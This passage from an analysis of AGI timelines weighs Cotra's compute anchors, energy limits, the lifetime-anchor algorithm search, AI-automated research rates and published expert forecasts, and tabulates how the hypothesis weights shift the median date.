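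Nobody will do 10^41 FLOP of ordinary computation in 2052, because chips will not improve nearly enough. Bhatia reports that the energy used to train the largest models doubles every year. If it kept doubling while training compute grew 3.6-fold a year, a run of 10^41 FLOP in 2052 would use as much electricity as the world now uses in about 600 years.

The 2040 date requires less computation because it assumes that algorithmic progress supplies almost half of the 14 orders of magnitude. The run would involve about 4 × 10^34 actual FLOP. If energy use kept doubling each year, the run would take a fifth of the world's annual electricity. That is barely imaginable, even assuming that chips become about 3,000 times more efficient in 14 years.

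It also assumes that algorithms for evolutionary search improve as fast as those for language models. The threefold rate measures the yearly fall in the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Some of that fall comes from better network designs and training text, which may do little for a search that must run each candidate through a long simulated life to find out how well it learns. Cotra allowed for five orders of magnitude of improvement in total, which would reduce the requirement to 10^36 FLOP. On H100s at peak speed, that would still take more electricity than the world generates in 6,000 years.

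A much more efficient search could avoid the problem. A saving of 10 orders of magnitude, one of those Shulman and Bostrom considered, would lower the requirement to 10^31 FLOP, the same as for the short-horizon network, and bring the date to between 2030 and 2034. Another they considered, 25 orders of magnitude, would lower it to 10^16 FLOP, which an H100 can do in under a minute. The date therefore depends far more on how much compute a more efficient search can save than on any growth rate.

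### When will somebody find the algorithm?

Under the lifetime anchor, the date is the year somebody discovers the algorithm plus the time it takes to turn it into a working machine. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes estimated only the second part. He gave a probability of more than about 25% that industry would be using the algorithm to train transformative AI within ten years of understanding it. The ten years allow for three to six years of engineering and, if the machine can learn mostly from recordings and simulations, perhaps less than five years of training runs.

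If somebody found the algorithm in 2030, that estimate would give a date as late as 2040. His 2025 prediction that superintelligence could follow within two years would give 2032 or sooner.

There is no good way to predict the discovery itself. One crude method is Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. It implies that a search that has failed for n years has an even chance of succeeding in the next n + 1. The result depends heavily on when the search began:

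| Start of the search | Years without success | Even chance of discovery by |
|---|---|---|
| Founding of AI as a field (1956) | 70 | 2097 |
| AlexNet (2012) | 14 | 2041 |
| First training run above 10^24 FLOP (2021) | 5 | 2032 |

The last row applies if researchers need to test ideas at the scale of a human lifetime, and the first applies if the obstacle is a missing idea that has little to do with hardware. But the rule assumes that each year of research is about as productive as the one before, which may no longer be true if AI does more of the research.

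OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code that serves models to users. OpenAI said in September that it had achieved its goal of an automated research intern, and it wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

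In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based this estimate on ratings from its own models. In Crox's central scenario, AI could automate at least 20% of AI research by the end of 2026. Progress looks roughly in line with that, though leading work under supervision is not the same as automating it.

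Research would speed up less than these percentages may suggest. If AI did 46% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go about 1.9 times as fast. At 26%, it would go about 1.4 times as fast. A lasting 1.9-fold increase would shorten the 15-year wait in the AlexNet row to eight years, giving an even chance of discovery by about 2035.

Even that may be too generous for now, because finding a new learning algorithm takes longer than four hours. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, some of its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. A learning algorithm meant to work over many years also takes much longer to test than a mathematical proof takes to check.

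The trend in both companies' measures still matters more than the current level. The measures rose sharply in about six months, and an automated researcher could try far more ideas than the people who have looked for the algorithm so far. If OpenAI meets its 2028 goal, the historical rate of discovery will be a poor guide to the future rate.

### What dates do researchers give?

Amodei gave some of the earliest dates. In his early 2026 interview with Patel, he gave about a 90% chance that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive within ten years, and his hunch was one to three years. In October 2025, Karpathy expected AI agents that can do an employee's job to take about a decade. Both expect these systems to grow out of language models, so they disagree about how many problems remain and how hard they are to fix.

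In a 2015 talk, Sutton gave human-level AI a 25% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. Language models have succeeded since then, but he thinks they are missing most of intelligence, so they may not have changed his mind much. His co-founder Javed estimated five to ten years, but only for low-power hardware. Silver and Sutton give no date for AGI in their chapter on experience.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a larger group when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record in forecasting contests, said 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026).

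| Source | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei (2026) | "Country of geniuses" | Probably 2027 to 2029, 90% by 2036 |
| Karpathy (2025) | Agents that can do an employee's job | About 2035 |
| Sutton (2015) | Human-level AI | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2040 |
| Silver and Sutton's chapter | AGI | None |
| Byrnes (2021) | Industrial use of a brain-like algorithm | Over 25% chance within 10 years of discovery |
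| Cotra (2022) | Transformative AI | Median 2040 |
| Experts (2026) | AI better than top professionals in all non-physical work | Median 2050 |
| Superforecasters (2026) | The same | Median 2047 |

The dates differ partly because the milestones differ. The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone isn't met if people stay ahead in even one occupation, even if AI has already transformed the economy. The panel also answered several months before the autumn's strongest models came out. Its dates are close to Cotra's original median, which turned out to assume much too slow growth. But a panelist who rejects her compute requirements could expect compute to grow quickly and still give a similar date, because they think the hardest occupations need something compute won't provide.

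Older forecasts based on the brain's speed look surprisingly good by comparison. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each predicted AGI in the late 2020s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. If they are right, it will be partly luck, because they, like Moravec, left out training.

### How much do the weights matter?

A simplified version of Cotra's method represents each hypothesis by its median compute requirement and adds up her weights from the smallest requirement to the largest. The running total is 5% after the lifetime hypothesis, 25% after the short-horizon network, 35% after the genome and 65% after the medium-horizon network. It passes 50% at the medium-horizon network, so that network's requirement, 3 × 10^34 FLOP, is the median of the mixture.

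The table shows the results for other weights. In the last two rows, the other possibilities share the remaining 40% in Cotra's proportions.

| Weights | Weight on 10^31 FLOP or less | Median requirement | Date at 10.7-fold | Date at 3.6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 25% | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 2034 | 2040 |
| Evolution's 10% moved to lifetime | 35% | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 2034 | 2040 |
| 60% on lifetime | 68% | 10^28 FLOP or less | No date from compute | No date from compute |
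| 60% on evolution | 11% | 10^41 FLOP | 2040 | 2052 |

Small changes at the two ends don't move the median, but they change the chance of a very early or very late date. Astral Codex Ten similarly found that keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result of Cotra's full model.

It also mistakenly rules out the short-horizon estimate on the grounds that models can do tasks that take people seconds and are not yet AGI. The length of a task is different from the horizon length in Cotra's formula, since a model may learn to do a day's work mainly from feedback on much shorter steps. No training run has used even a thousandth of 10^31 FLOP, so the short-horizon estimate remains possible.

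Putting most of the weight on the lifetime anchor can make the expected date later, because compute is no longer the obstacle but finding the algorithm may take longer than waiting for hardware. Counting the search from AlexNet gives an even chance of finding the algorithm by 2041, before adding time for engineering, while Cotra's weights with the faster growth rate give 2034. Someone who becomes convinced that AGI needs a brain-like algorithm could therefore reasonably expect it later than someone who thinks ordinary training will work with 10 million times more compute.
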